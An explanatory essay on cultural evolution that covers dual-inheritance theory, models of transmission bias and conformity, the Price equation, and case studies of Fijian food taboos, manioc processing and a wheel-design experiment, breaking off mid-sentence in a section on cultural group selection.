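# Cultural Evolution as a Model of How Practices Spread Without Anyone Intending the Result

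## How practices can spread without anyone intending the result

Cultural evolution is change over time in the beliefs, norms, skills and practices that people learn from one another, and also the field that studies this change. The field's best-known theory, dual-inheritance theory, holds that people inherit behaviour through both genes and culture, each with its own rules. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. One implication is that a practice can become common simply because of who copies whom, whether or not anybody wanted it to. Most of the research concerns human societies, though according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now also ask how AI might shape cultural evolution.

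Cultural evolution describes the spread of cultural variants, which are competing versions of a belief, norm, skill or practice that people can acquire from others. For example, planting hybrid corn and planting the old seed are competing variants. A carrier is anyone or anything that holds a variant and can pass it on. Carriers are usually people, but they can also be groups or AI systems. They acquire variants through social learning, which includes imitation, teaching, conversation and reading.

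People rely on social learning more than they tend to notice. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) describes Robert Burke's expedition across Australia, which set out in 1860 with twelve weeks of food. Burke and two companions, Wills and King, ended up living mostly on bread made from nardoo, a fern they had seen Aboriginal people eat. They ate enough of it but still starved, because nardoo is toxic and barely digestible unless it is prepared in a particular way, and they had copied the food without the preparation. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because an Aboriginal group, the Yantruwanta, took him in. The paper adds that people often follow such local rules with little or no idea why they work. *The cultural evolution of technology* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich) makes the same point about technology, arguing that complex tools are invented by populations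 rather than individuals.

Selection among cultural variants needs three conditions, none of which requires anyone to have a goal. People must differ in which variant they hold (variation). The difference must affect how often people copy, keep or pass on each variant (consequences for spread). And learners must resemble the people they learned from more than they resemble everyone else (inheritance). Darwin required much the same of organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* entry explains that his argument needs offspring to resemble their parents but does not depend on why they do. The resemblance can therefore come from learning as well as from genes.

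Critics have mostly doubted the inheritance condition, because people make errors when they copy and blend what they learn from several teachers. Boyd and Richerson answered with a small model, which *Modeling Cultural Evolution* (McElreath and Henrich, 2006) describes. Each learner copies two teachers with some error and averages the results. If V is the variation in the population and ε is the variance of the errors, then after one generation V′ = ½(V + ε). With perfect copying (ε = 0), blending halves the variation every generation until almost none remains. With errors, variation settles at V = ε, so copying errors maintain the differences that selection acts on.

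An experiment by the cognitive scientist Bill Thompson, which Boyd described in Joseph Walker's interview *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, points the same way. Participants tried to learn a good sorting procedure. Perhaps one in ten found it alone, and about half of those who copied it got it wrong. Yet when participants could see how well others had scored, the best procedure spread through the whole population. When they could see others' methods but not their scores, it stayed about as common as invention alone would make it. Boyd recalled these figures in conversation, but the logic holds without them, because even quite inaccurate copying can spread a practice if selection is strong enough to offset the errors.

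### From Campbell to two inheritances

Darwin wrote of a struggle for life among words, and William James drew the parallel between social and biological evolution in 1880. The modern theory starts with the American psychologist Donald Campbell. *Evolution*, an homage to Campbell by Richerson and Boyd, ranks his 1965 essay "Variation and Selective Retention in Sociocultural Systems" among the earliest and most influential attempts to apply Darwinian theory to culture. In a later address, Campbell described both biological and social evolution with the slogan "blind variation and systematic selective retention". The variation is blind in that people try things without knowing which will last, and something other than their foresight selects among them.

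Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, a geneticist, and Marcus Feldman, a mathematical biologist, supplied the equations that Campbell's programme lacked in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), borrowing heavily from population genetics. They distinguished three kinds of learning: from parents (vertical transmission), from other adults of the parents' generation (oblique) and from peers (horizontal). The distinction matters because a practice that leaves people with fewer children would tend to die out if children learned only from their parents, but it can spread once people also learn from teachers and friends.

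Richerson told Walker that as a new faculty member he had to help teach a course on human ecology, so he looked for what anthropologists knew about cultural adaptation. He found plenty of examples but, in his view, no plausible account of how the adaptations came about. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) offered one, with chapters on each of the forces that make a cultural variant more or less common.

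The "dual" in dual inheritance is easiest to see in symbols. Let g be the frequency of some gene, p the frequency of some cultural variant and E the environment. McElreath and Henrich write the change in each as a function of all three:

Δg = F(g, p, E)  
Δp = G(g, p, E)

The equation for genetic change includes culture, and the equation for cultural change includes genes. Farming, for example, spread as a cultural practice, and Boyd told Walker that it then created selection for genes that help people cope with starch and with the diseases of village life. A person has two genetic parents, who contribute about equally, but may have dozens of cultural parents, who contribute very unequally. Genes barely change over a few decades, so a model of a changing norm can usually hold the genetic variable g fixed and track only the cultural variable p.

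### Three senses of "independent of intentions"

People who say that culture evolves independently of intentions may be making any of three claims, and the claims are easy to run together.

Sometimes people have no intention about the result at all. Darwin, following the linguist Max Müller, held that shorter and easier words keep replacing longer ones. Speakers want to be understood and have no plan for the vocabulary. Boyd told Walker that Stone Age farmers similarly domesticated most of our animals without trying to, because they kept the ones they liked.

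Sometimes people intend one result and get another. Richerson told Walker about a friend whose father ran the National Bison Range in the American West in the 1940s and 1950s. The managers wanted wild animals because they were breeding bison to release. But the wildest bulls broke fences and crushed cowboys, so the managers sent those bulls to the butcher more often. The herd grew tamer even though they were trying to keep it wild. Bison inherit tameness through genes, so this is not cultural evolution, but it illustrates how a long run of small, sensible decisions can work against the purpose of the people making them.

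People copy wants as well as techniques, so their intentions are sometimes themselves products of selection. Henrich and McElreath point out that learners can acquire from their culture the cues that make an idea attractive to them. In a modelling guide's chapter on the *social learning of social learning rules*, Alberto Acerbi and his co-authors make the related point that when, what and from whom people learn can also change by cultural evolution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions enormous mansions as a possible result of runaway copying of prestigious people. Someone who builds the biggest house on the street does so intentionally, but acquired the wish for it through the same copying that spread such houses.

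The distinction between these claims matters because they imply different degrees of control. Where nobody had thought about the result, pointing it out may be enough for people to change it. The bison managers would have had to live with dangerous bulls even if they had known what was happening. And where selection has shaped people's aims, they learn little from finding that a change fits those aims. Intentions still matter in all this. Richerson and Boyd (2005), in *Not By Genes Alone*, say that people choose which variants to adopt and build institutions, such as political parties and research universities, to steer cultural change. But they doubt how well the steering works, and call cultural evolution "a very big dog on the end of our leash."

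### The forces, and where purpose enters

How much culture pulls against genetic influence depends on which forces are at work. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, argues that formal models turn vague assumptions into clear claims that people can compare and test. This helps a good deal here because "selection", used loosely, can mean many different things.

Guided variation is change that comes from individuals learning or improving a variant for themselves before they pass it on. It is where individual purpose enters the theory most plainly. A biological mutation is no likelier to occur because the organism needs it. People, by contrast, can aim a new variant at a problem, as *Model 2* of Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R* (2025) notes. The example in Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, is a farmer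 who plants a trial patch of a new wheat and switches if it beats the old one by a wide enough margin. Suppose that in each round a farmer's own evidence favours the new wheat clearly with probability P₁, favours the old wheat clearly with probability P₂, and otherwise, with probability L, settles nothing. If p is the share of farmers growing the new wheat, then

p′ = P₁ + Lp

where p′ is the share one round later. Take P₁ = 0.10, P₂ = 0.02 and L = 0.88, and start with nobody growing it. After one round 10 per cent of farmers do, after two rounds nearly 19 per cent, and growth slows from there until the share levels off at about 83 per cent. It never reaches everyone, because a bad season on the trial patch keeps misleading a few. Farmers who demand stronger evidence switch more slowly but make fewer mistakes.

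Cultural selection works differently. It is change in how common variants are because people copy, keep or pass on some more than others, and it depends on transmission biases, which are regular tendencies to copy some variants or some people more than others. A content bias is a tendency to copy a variant because of what it is: useful, tasty, memorable, easy to say. *Model 3* in Mesoudi's tutorial derives its effect in a few lines. A share 1 − p of the population lacks the favoured variant. Each of these people meets somebody at random, who holds the variant with probability p, and then switches with probability B. So

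p′ = p + Bp(1 − p)

If B = 0.1 and 1 per cent of people hold the variant at the start, the first round adds only a tenth of a percentage point. The variant takes nearly fifty rounds to reach half the population. The gain peaks at that point, at 2.5 percentage points a round, then shrinks as fewer people are left to convert.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much variation there is. At p = 0 it is zero, so the change is also zero, however large B is. If everyone in a population farms the same way, content bias will not change how they farm, because there is no better method to copy. Guided variation changes it immediately, and does so fastest at this point. Purposeful learning can therefore begin without existing differences, and it often supplies the differences that selection needs.

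Henrich used this contrast as a test. If most change came from people working things out for themselves, adoption curves should rise steeply from the first day and then flatten. But the more than 3,000 studies of how innovations spread mostly report S-shaped curves with a slow start. Hybrid corn in two Iowa farming communities took nine years to reach a fifth of farmers and only six more to reach nearly all. Henrich concluded that biased copying is the main force in the spread of new behaviour. The corn also spread faster than its merits alone would suggest. It yielded about 20 per cent more than the older varieties, but McElreath and Henrich found that a simple imitation model matches the speed only with an advantage of about 50 per cent. Still, as *Model 3* warns, many processes can generate S-curves, sometimes including individual learning, so the shape is decent evidence for copying but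 not proof. The algebra at p = 0 holds whether or not Henrich's conclusion is right.

Individual learning and biased copying, which Henrich's model combines, can also work against each other. Suppose that in each round one person in a hundred gets clear evidence in favour of a practice, five in a hundred get clear evidence against it, and the rest learn nothing decisive. With evidence alone, the practice settles at about 17 per cent of the population. If there is also a content bias of B = 0.2 towards the practice, perhaps because it makes a good story, it settles at about 77 per cent. The practice becomes common even though everyone who checks carefully is trying to get the right answer and most of those who reach a verdict reject it.

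Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people who are admired or successful, including habits unrelated to their success. Joseph Henrich's example is Americans who shave their heads because Michael Jordan does. The same recursion applies, but B now measures how attractive the carriers are, rather than the variant. Learners can see that a neighbour farms well more easily than they can tell whether the cause is the weeding, the cooking or the sacrifices to the spirits, so copying everything may be the best they can do. Useless habits therefore spread along with useful ones, without anyone having to select them. Fieldwork in Fiji by Henrich and James Broesch, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people were more likely to take questions about fishing to those they thought good at growing yams.

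Natural selection, a separate force from any bias in copying, makes a variant more common when its carriers live longer, have more children to teach, or otherwise get more chances to pass it on. McElreath and Henrich cite religious groups that grow at different rates because their beliefs about fertility differ. If children from large families tend to keep their parents' beliefs, beliefs that favour large families spread even if no one converts.

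Finally, random cultural drift is change caused by chance in who copies whom. *Unbiased transmission*, another chapter of the guide by Acerbi and his co-authors, models the baseline case, in which each person copies someone at random. On average, p does not change. In any one round, though, some carriers are copied more than others by luck, and p typically moves by √(p(1 − p)/N) in a population of N people. For a variant that half the people hold, that is five percentage points in a village of a hundred and half a point in a town of ten thousand. If the copying goes on long enough, one variant takes over entirely, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its starting share.

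### A better variant that cannot spread

Conformist bias is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. If 70 per cent of people hold variant A, an unbiased learner adopts A with probability 0.7, while a conformist adopts it with a higher probability.

*Model 5* in Mesoudi's tutorial follows Boyd and Richerson in giving each learner three randomly chosen people to observe, the smallest number that guarantees a majority. If all three hold A, the learner adopts A. If two do, the chance is 2/3 + D/3 where an unbiased learner's would be 2/3. If one does, it is 1/3 − D/3, and if none does it is zero. D runs from 0 (no conformity) to 1 (always follow the majority of the three). Weighting each case by how often it comes up gives

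p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

which simplifies to

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when A is in the majority and negative when it is in the minority, so whichever variant starts out more common takes over. An exactly even split is unstable, because any small shift gives one variant the majority.

People have good reasons to copy the majority. Henrich and McElreath imagine hunters who each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing from their own experience that blowguns are slightly better than bows. A hunter who looks at ten others and follows the majority raises that chance to about 75 per cent. Several experiments have found this kind of conformity, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Lewens thinks the theoretical and empirical cases for it are both weaker than they first appear.

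Now put the two biases together. Suppose a new variant really is better, that people can tell, and that their preference for it has strength B = 0.1. Suppose they are also moderately conformist, with D = 0.3. If both effects operate in the same round and simply add up,

p′ = p + p(1 − p)[B + D(2p − 1)]

and the new variant gains ground only when the square bracket is positive. With these numbers the bracket is 0.1 + 0.3(2p − 1), or 0.6p − 0.2, which is zero at p = 1/3.

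| Share holding the better variant | Effect of content bias | Effect of conformist bias | Share one round later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.6 points | −2.9 points | 18.7% |
| 33.3% | +2.2 points | −2.2 points | 33.3% |
| 40% | +2.4 points | −1.4 points | 41.0% |
| 60% | +2.4 points | +1.4 points | 63.8% |

The better variant takes over if its frequency starts above a third, and dwindles towards zero if it starts below. In general the threshold is ½ − B/(2D). If B is at least as large as D, there is no threshold, and the better variant can spread from any starting frequency. Henrich derives an equivalent formula and connects it to the experience of aid agencies and governments, who have found that paying people to adopt an innovation often works if the payments last until roughly 20 to 30 per cent have adopted it, after which it spreads without them.

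The example shows how a population can keep a practice that its members would rate as worse if they compared the two side by side. Nobody defends the old practice. Each learner gives some weight to what most people do, which is often wise, but together these choices keep the better practice from spreading. In a small enough population, chance can reverse this. When a quarter of the people in a village of thirty hold the new variant, chance alone moves that share by about eight percentage points a round, so a lucky year might raise it past the threshold above which the variant spreads. In a large city that will practically never happen, so someone has to promote the new variant deliberately.

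### Splitting change into selection and alteration

The recursions assume that a variant arrives as it left. Often it does not, and then an observer who sees the average practice shift would like to know how much came from people copying some carriers more than others and how much from people altering what they copied. George Price, an American who took up population genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two. In words:

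change in the average = selection (how strongly a carrier's value goes with its number of learners) + alteration (the average difference between learners and the people they learned from, counting each carrier by its number of learners)

In symbols, with z for a carrier's value on some scale, w for its number of learners, Δz for the average alteration among those learners, and a bar for an average over carriers:

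Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Suppose four religious teachers fast 2, 4, 6 and 8 days a year, an average of 5. The stricter teachers tend to attract more pupils, with 1, 1, 2 and 4 respectively, an average of 2. If the pupils copied their teachers exactly, they would fast an average of (2 + 4 + 12 + 32)/8 = 6.25 days. Selection therefore contributes +1.25, which matches the covariance term, 2.5/2. If every pupil instead fasts one day fewer than their teacher, alteration contributes −1 and the new average is 5.25.

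Two strong processes nearly cancelled each other out, so a historian with only the averages, 5 and 5.25, would conclude that hardly anything was happening. If each pupil had dropped a day and a half, fasting would have become laxer even though the strictest teachers had the most followers.

Either term of Price's equation can include intended and unintended changes. Pupils may choose a strict teacher for his strictness or because his house is nearest, and they may shorten the fast on principle or because they forgot a day. The alteration term includes guided variation and any pull towards an attractor, a form towards which people tend to reshape a variant as they repeatedly pass it on. How much of culture such pulls explain is disputed. The equation is true of any such process by definition, so it cannot explain why the strict teachers were popular. It is still useful for keeping track of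 change, and one can apply it again to separate change between groups from change within them.

### Slow value drift

Everything so far applies to seeds and hunting weapons as well as to morals. Slow value drift is the case where the variants are values. The norms and goals a society acts on gradually change in a direction that nobody chose and that its earlier members would not endorse. The definition leaves open whether the change is for the worse. An adoption curve alone cannot show whether a change meets the definition, because that depends on what people were trying to do and what their predecessors would have thought of the outcome.

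Despite their similar names, slow value drift and random cultural drift behave in nearly opposite ways. Random cultural drift has no direction and weakens as the population grows, whereas slow value drift has a direction, usually because of a bias, a difference in survival, or a steady alteration in how the practice is passed on, and a large population does not prevent it. Suppose two norms each start with half the population in a country of a million people, with one round of copying a year and a content bias of just B = 0.01 in favour of one of them. In the first year the bias adds a quarter of a percentage point to the favoured norm's share, too little for any survey to detect, and chance moves the share by about a twentieth of a point. After a century the bias has raised the share from 50 to about 73 per cent, while chance would typically have moved it by only half a point, because its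 yearly effects cancel out as often as they add up. In a village of a hundred people, however, chance shifts the share by about five points a year, enough to hide the effect of the bias.

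## Food taboos, manioc processing and a wheel experiment

If a weak bias can shift a whole population over a century, it might also build up something useful that nobody in the population designed or could explain. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that this kind of social learning, rather than individual cleverness, let humans spread across more of the earth than any other land species. Their argument depends on practices that are causally opaque, meaning that the people who use them cannot easily work out what each step does or whether it matters. Showing that a practice is opaque is harder than it looks, because people can be wrong about how it works and still have a good reason for doing it.

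### Fish that pregnant women avoid

Villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins, which come from a marine microorganism and build up in large predators. The poisoning causes vomiting, joint pain and a burning sensation when cool water touches the skin. It is only occasionally fatal, but the toxins can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. For *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (2010), Joseph and Natalie Henrich interviewed a random sample of 60 adults in three villages, and 58 per cent remembered at least one episode of poisoning.

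They also asked mothers about 17 foods. At least 87 per cent said that pregnant women must not eat rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark or sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. Red snapper, which is also well known for carrying toxins, was not on the checklist, but women named it unprompted about as often as the others. Fewer than 5 per cent avoided staples such as yams and cassava. Everyone else in the villages ate the forbidden species, and prized moray eel and turtle. For breastfeeding, the share of women reporting a taboo fell from 87 to 52 per cent for shark and from 90 to 30 per cent for turtle. Shark and turtle are the least toxic of the five, and nursing mothers need more food.

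To find out whether the taboos work, Henrich and Henrich took reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies. Women had a 7 per cent chance of fish poisoning in an ordinary year, 4.3 per cent in a year of pregnancy and 2.7 per cent in a year of breastfeeding. Many women cannot stand the smell of fish in the first trimester, which would lower the rate even without a taboo. When those months were left out, the rate was still about 30 per cent below normal during pregnancy and about 60 per cent below normal during breastfeeding.

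Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that this does not prove the taboos caused the drop. Almost every woman observes them, so there is no comparison group, and the figures rely on memory. Somewhat oddly, the rate was also lowest during breastfeeding, when women observed fewer taboos. Perhaps shark and turtle hardly matter, or nursing mothers eat differently in ways nobody recorded. The match between the forbidden species and the toxic ones is better evidence, because it would be a strange coincidence if the taboos had nothing to do with poison.

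Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* overstates how little the women knew about why they avoided these foods. It retells their best-known answer, that a mother who eats shark will have a baby with shark skin, and concludes that they didn't really know the reason. According to the paper's supplement, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010), the women agreed that the forbidden foods harm the baby and disagreed only about how. When asked to list what they avoided, four in five named a general category such as "poison fish" or "big fish". 68 per cent of mothers could describe a case or two in which breaking a taboo had hurt a child.

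Still, the women could not have worked out the list from their own observations. Many retold the same few incidents, often second-hand, and someone who acted only on those stories would have kept eating rock cod, shark and red snapper. Yasawans do not class shark or turtle as poison fish, yet they forbid both to pregnant women. So the women understood the purpose of the taboos and part of the danger, but took much of the detail on trust.

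They learned the taboos mostly from family. When asked how they learned them, 77 per cent mentioned their mothers, 61 per cent their grandmothers and 37 per cent their mothers-in-law, while only 4 per cent mentioned direct experience. In Bouwaqa, a community of two villages, 23 per cent also named "wise women", older women respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Villagers largely agreed on who these were, and one woman received 60 nominations.

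Prestige bias could have built the list without anybody working it out. Suppose some women happened to avoid moray eel, for whatever reason, and their babies did slightly better. Those women would be somewhat more likely to become respected grandmothers, and younger women would copy their diet along with everything else about them. Once the taboo is common, copying one's mother is enough to learn it, but it is not quite enough to preserve it. If 5 per cent of daughters in each generation fail to pick it up (an invented figure), the share of women observing it falls from 100 to about 60 per cent in ten generations and keeps falling. Now let 23 per cent of each generation learn from a wise woman who has it right. If p is the share observing the taboo, then

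p′ = 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.95p

which settles at about 86 per cent. A minority who check with an expert can therefore keep the practice common indefinitely. The calculation assumes that the experts do have it right, and that is the weak link. Henrich and Henrich showed that age and a reputation for knowing medicinal plants predict who counts as wise. For the process to work, those women must also have better taboos than their neighbours.

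Other taboos came from people reshaping what they had learned. About a fifth of women avoided freshwater eel during pregnancy, although it is not toxic. Villagers see it as similar to moray eel. The women who avoided it agreed less with the consensus on other foods (87 per cent against 93), so they may have received incomplete information and filled the gaps by analogy.

Harmful rules can spread through the same channel. Fish is among the most nourishing foods available to fishing families in the Komodo District of eastern Indonesia, but mothers there teach their daughters to keep it from infants and young children for fear of allergies and upset stomachs. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that in the wet season 32 per cent of mothers ate fish when their child did not.

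### The last steps of making manioc safe

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds much of the tropics, and its bitter varieties release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, which breaks open the cells and lets the cyanide out. They then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them into bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it dropped at each stage.

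Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day processing manioc. Joseph Henrich, whom Slate Star Codex quotes at length, considers a mother who wonders whether every step is necessary. If she only boils the roots, she removes the bitterness and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea that badly prepared manioc causes. But enough cyanide remains to poison her family slowly. The symptoms, which according to Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* (2016) include neurological problems and paralysis of the legs, take years to appear, so she has little reason to blame the cooking. She has probably never seen a case of this poisoning, because the full procedure prevents it. Henrich concludes that people are better off copying every step on faith.

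Conformist bias would protect such a procedure, because people who copy the majority pass over a tempting shortcut while it is rare, just as they can pass over a better variant. But conformity cannot explain how the full procedure became common. It must have spread because households that happened to let the pulp rest stayed healthier, and so had more surviving children to teach or more neighbours copying them.

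Mercier and Morin offer a simpler explanation in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* Anyone can notice that the laborious early steps remove the bitterness and stop people from getting violently sick. Only the resting stage has no obvious purpose, so they emailed Dufour to ask whether it changed the taste. She replied that the delay gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a more bread-like texture, which Tukanoans prefer, and that people often remarked on how well a particular woman baked. She added that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort." People therefore need little faith in the tradition to wait two days for better bread.

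Other evidence suggests that these women know what they are doing. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, note that Tukanoans grow mainly high-cyanide varieties even though low-cyanide ones are available. Dufour (2017), in *Toxic Varieties of Manioc in Amazonia*, suggests that higher yields may explain this, and reports that women choose a variety mainly by the food they intend to make from it. A reader commenting on Mercier and Morin's post described a case from elsewhere, in which Hans Rosling, then a district doctor, traced a 1981 outbreak of paralysis to farmers who had sold their processed cassava at record prices and come home so hungry that they ate the roots raw. Everyone there had always known that cassava needs three days of processing. Mercier replied that this sounded like acute poisoning, which people can link to its cause, whereas Henrich's argument concerns slow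 poisoning.

Taste may not explain why Tukanoans rest the pulp, because people come to like the food they grow up with. Tukanoans might rest it because their mothers did, and prefer sour bread as a result. Mercier and Morin concede this and propose giving both kinds of bread to people from several cultures, but nobody seems to have run the test.

Henrich's best reply is the history of manioc in Africa. The Portuguese brought the crop to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods for processing it. It spread fast, yet chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem there centuries later. If noticing bitterness and sickness were enough to lead people to a safe procedure, more of them should have found one by now. But this history is also a problem for explanations based on selective copying, which has had the same four centuries to spread safe methods. Some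 African groups did develop effective ones, but these have spread slowly.

### A wheel that improved without better theories

Nobody watched the Fijian taboos or the manioc procedure develop, so Maxime Derex, Boyd and their colleagues tried to produce the same kind of improvement in a laboratory. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which allowed 20,736 designs. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, because closer weights let it spin up faster, and on its centre of mass, which gives it a better initial push if it starts high and forward. The two conflict because moving a weight outwards to improve the push also makes the wheel harder to turn.

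The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. Their pay depended partly on how well the next person did. Afterwards each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win, or whether they would tie.

| | First in the chain | Fifth in the chain |
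|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres an hour | 145.7 metres an hour |
| Correct predictions out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The best possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains closed about 70 per cent of the gap between their starting speed and the maximum. Guessing would score about 3.3 on the test, so the students understood a little at the start and their understanding did not improve.

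In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors or were irrelevant, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got a complete one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor learned that factor better but the other one worse, apparently because they stopped trying designs that would have revealed its effect.

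The students kept designs that had scored well, changed them a little, and passed on the result. Accurate copying mattered because it preserved good settings that nobody could have worked out from principles. Prestige bias did not contribute, since each student had only one person to copy.

The students had some useful intuitions, even though they did poorly on the test of understanding. They tended to keep the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or shift it towards the upper right, where it helps. They may also have learned something along the way, since the estimated change in understanding per generation ran from −0.34 to +0.25 points, and the upper end would add up to a full point over a chain. François Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021) and found that understanding rose along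 with speed. The original result is therefore good evidence that a design can improve faster than people's understanding of it, but weaker evidence that their understanding doesn't improve at all.

A bigger difficulty in applying the result to manioc is that every student saw the wheel's speed within half a minute, while a Tukanoan baker gets no comparable feedback about chronic cyanide poisoning. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would keep a step whose benefit they cannot see.

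### Keeping what seems to work

The Fijian mothers wanted healthy babies, the Tukanoan bakers wanted good bread and the students wanted a fast wheel. The anthropologist Manvir Singh thinks that purposes like these largely explain which practices people keep. *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* (Singh, 2022) defines subjective selection as people's tendency to keep cultural variants that they perceive as satisfying their goals. *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (Singh, 2025) uses it to explain why shamans, hero stories and dance songs appear in so many societies. People everywhere want to heal the sick, explain misfortune and calm their infants, and they keep adjusting their traditions until these seem to work.

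Singh's account covers useless practices as easily as useful ones, because a healing ritual needs only to look effective. It also fits the wheel experiment well. The students did not know why a design was fast, but they knew that it was fast and kept it for that reason. The experiment tested only whether they understood why a design worked, not whether they chose it because it worked.

The Fijian taboo fits less neatly because harm to a baby from one meal of fish is rare and hard to trace, so most women must get their belief that the taboo is useful from other people. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, a reply to Singh, extends this point to goals, which people also learn from one another and which change over time. If Tukanoan children come to like sour bread because they grow up eating it, then choosing bread for its taste explains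 why the practice continues but not how it began.

We cannot tell which of these accounts is right from the usefulness of a practice. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulates populations of 1,000 singers whose songs become simpler, and so easier to learn, over 20 generations. In the first population, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In the second, they choose teachers at random but forget the harder passages. In the third, they prefer teachers with complicated songs but forget even more. The three curves look almost identical, although selection favours simplicity in the first population, has no effect in the second and opposes simplicity in the third. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know who learned from whom and what each learner changed, the two factors that Price's equation separates.

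Even that would not show whether people chose on purpose. The best test is a case where the benefit people perceive differs from the benefit they get. One example is a step in manioc processing that removes cyanide but makes no difference to taste, texture or effort. If bakers drop it about as readily as they drop a useless step, and households that keep it gain no extra learners, then perceived usefulness determines whether people keep the step. If it persists because healthier households leave more children or attract more imitators, although nobody credits the step, that is blind selection. A step that improves the bread but does nothing for safety would allow the reverse test.

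A version of this may already be happening in Fiji. In Bukama, the third village, nobody mentioned learning taboos from wise women. A resort opened on the village's land in 1992, and about three-quarters of the adults work there. Henrich and Henrich suspect that earning money has replaced traditional knowledge as the way to win respect, and they predict that Bukama's taboos will drift away from the present consensus over the next few generations. If that happens while mothers worry about their babies as much as ever, then respect for wise women had been maintaining the consensus. If the women instead keep avoiding barracuda and drop only the taboos on harmless species, without a clinic having told them which species are dangerous, then they understood more about the taboos than the theory assumes.

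## Competition between groups in New Guinea and East Africa

The Fijian taboos protect the babies of the women who observe them, but other norms require people to make sacrifices for others, such as joining a dangerous raid or leaving a stranger's cattle alone. If people copy neighbours who do well, such norms should die out, because people who ignore them do better than others in their group. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2003) quotes at length Darwin's argument that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe but give the tribe an immense advantage over its rivals. Modern researchers apply this argument to culture. In what they call cultural group selection, variants spread because the groups that hold them grow, last longer, attract migrants or are imitated by other groups.

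### Survival, imitation and migration

In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) describe three routes by which a norm that helps a group can spread.

One way a norm can spread is that groups with it survive and grow. A group with the norm wins more wars, gets through shortages or avoids internal feuds, then founds daughter groups that keep the norm. Nobody has to notice that the norm is connected to the group's success. This process is slow because rival groups have to shrink or break up.

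People also imitate successful groups. Societies that lose wars, or expect to, often adopt the technology and institutions of stronger ones. A new practice spreads faster when influential members adopt it, because others copy them.

Finally, people move between groups. Richerson and colleagues cite experiments in which participants readily left groups that could not punish free riders for groups that could. They also point to the many migrants who leave countries with weak rule of law for countries where it is stronger. A group that loses members this way becomes a weaker competitor, and its leaders may start copying the norms of the group those members are joining.

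Imitation and migration depend on human choice, though a group's survival and growth need not. But people are usually attracted by a group's success rather than by the norms behind it. A migrant wants safety and better wages, and may have no opinion about the customs that produce them. Even people who try to copy a foreign institution seldom see the whole system of rules at work, so they can easily copy the wrong part.

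### A costly norm that spreads

The Price equation can separate selection between groups from selection within them. Let P be the share of a group's members who hold the norm and W the average number of learners per member. With groups of equal size,

ΔP̄ = Cov(W, P)/W̄ + E(WΔP)/W̄

The covariance term measures selection between groups, and is positive when groups with more holders gain more learners. ΔP is the change within a group, found by applying the equation again to the group's members.

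Suppose two villages of 100 people have a norm of giving grain to a common store. In Hill village 80 people follow it, and in River village 20 do. Each person has, on average, one learner plus 0.5 times the fraction of their village that gives, because a fuller store feeds more children and attracts more newcomers. Givers average 0.1 fewer learners than this because they give up grain. Learners copy the person they learn from exactly and stay in the village.

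| | Hill | River | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who give | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Learners per giver | 1.3 | 1.0 | |
| Learners per non-giver | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Average learners per villager | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Share who give, one round later | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Giving becomes less common in both villages but more common overall, because Hill village has grown to 132 people and River village only to 108. Selection between the villages adds 3.0 percentage points, and selection within them subtracts 1.3.

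Whether such a norm spreads depends on how different the groups are. The usual measure is Fₛₜ, the proportion of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same share of holders and 1 if each group is unanimous but they disagree with one another. In the example the variance between villages is 0.3² = 0.09 and the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Fₛₜ is 0.36. If b is the benefit to a group when everyone follows the norm and c is the cost to each person who does, the norm gains ground when

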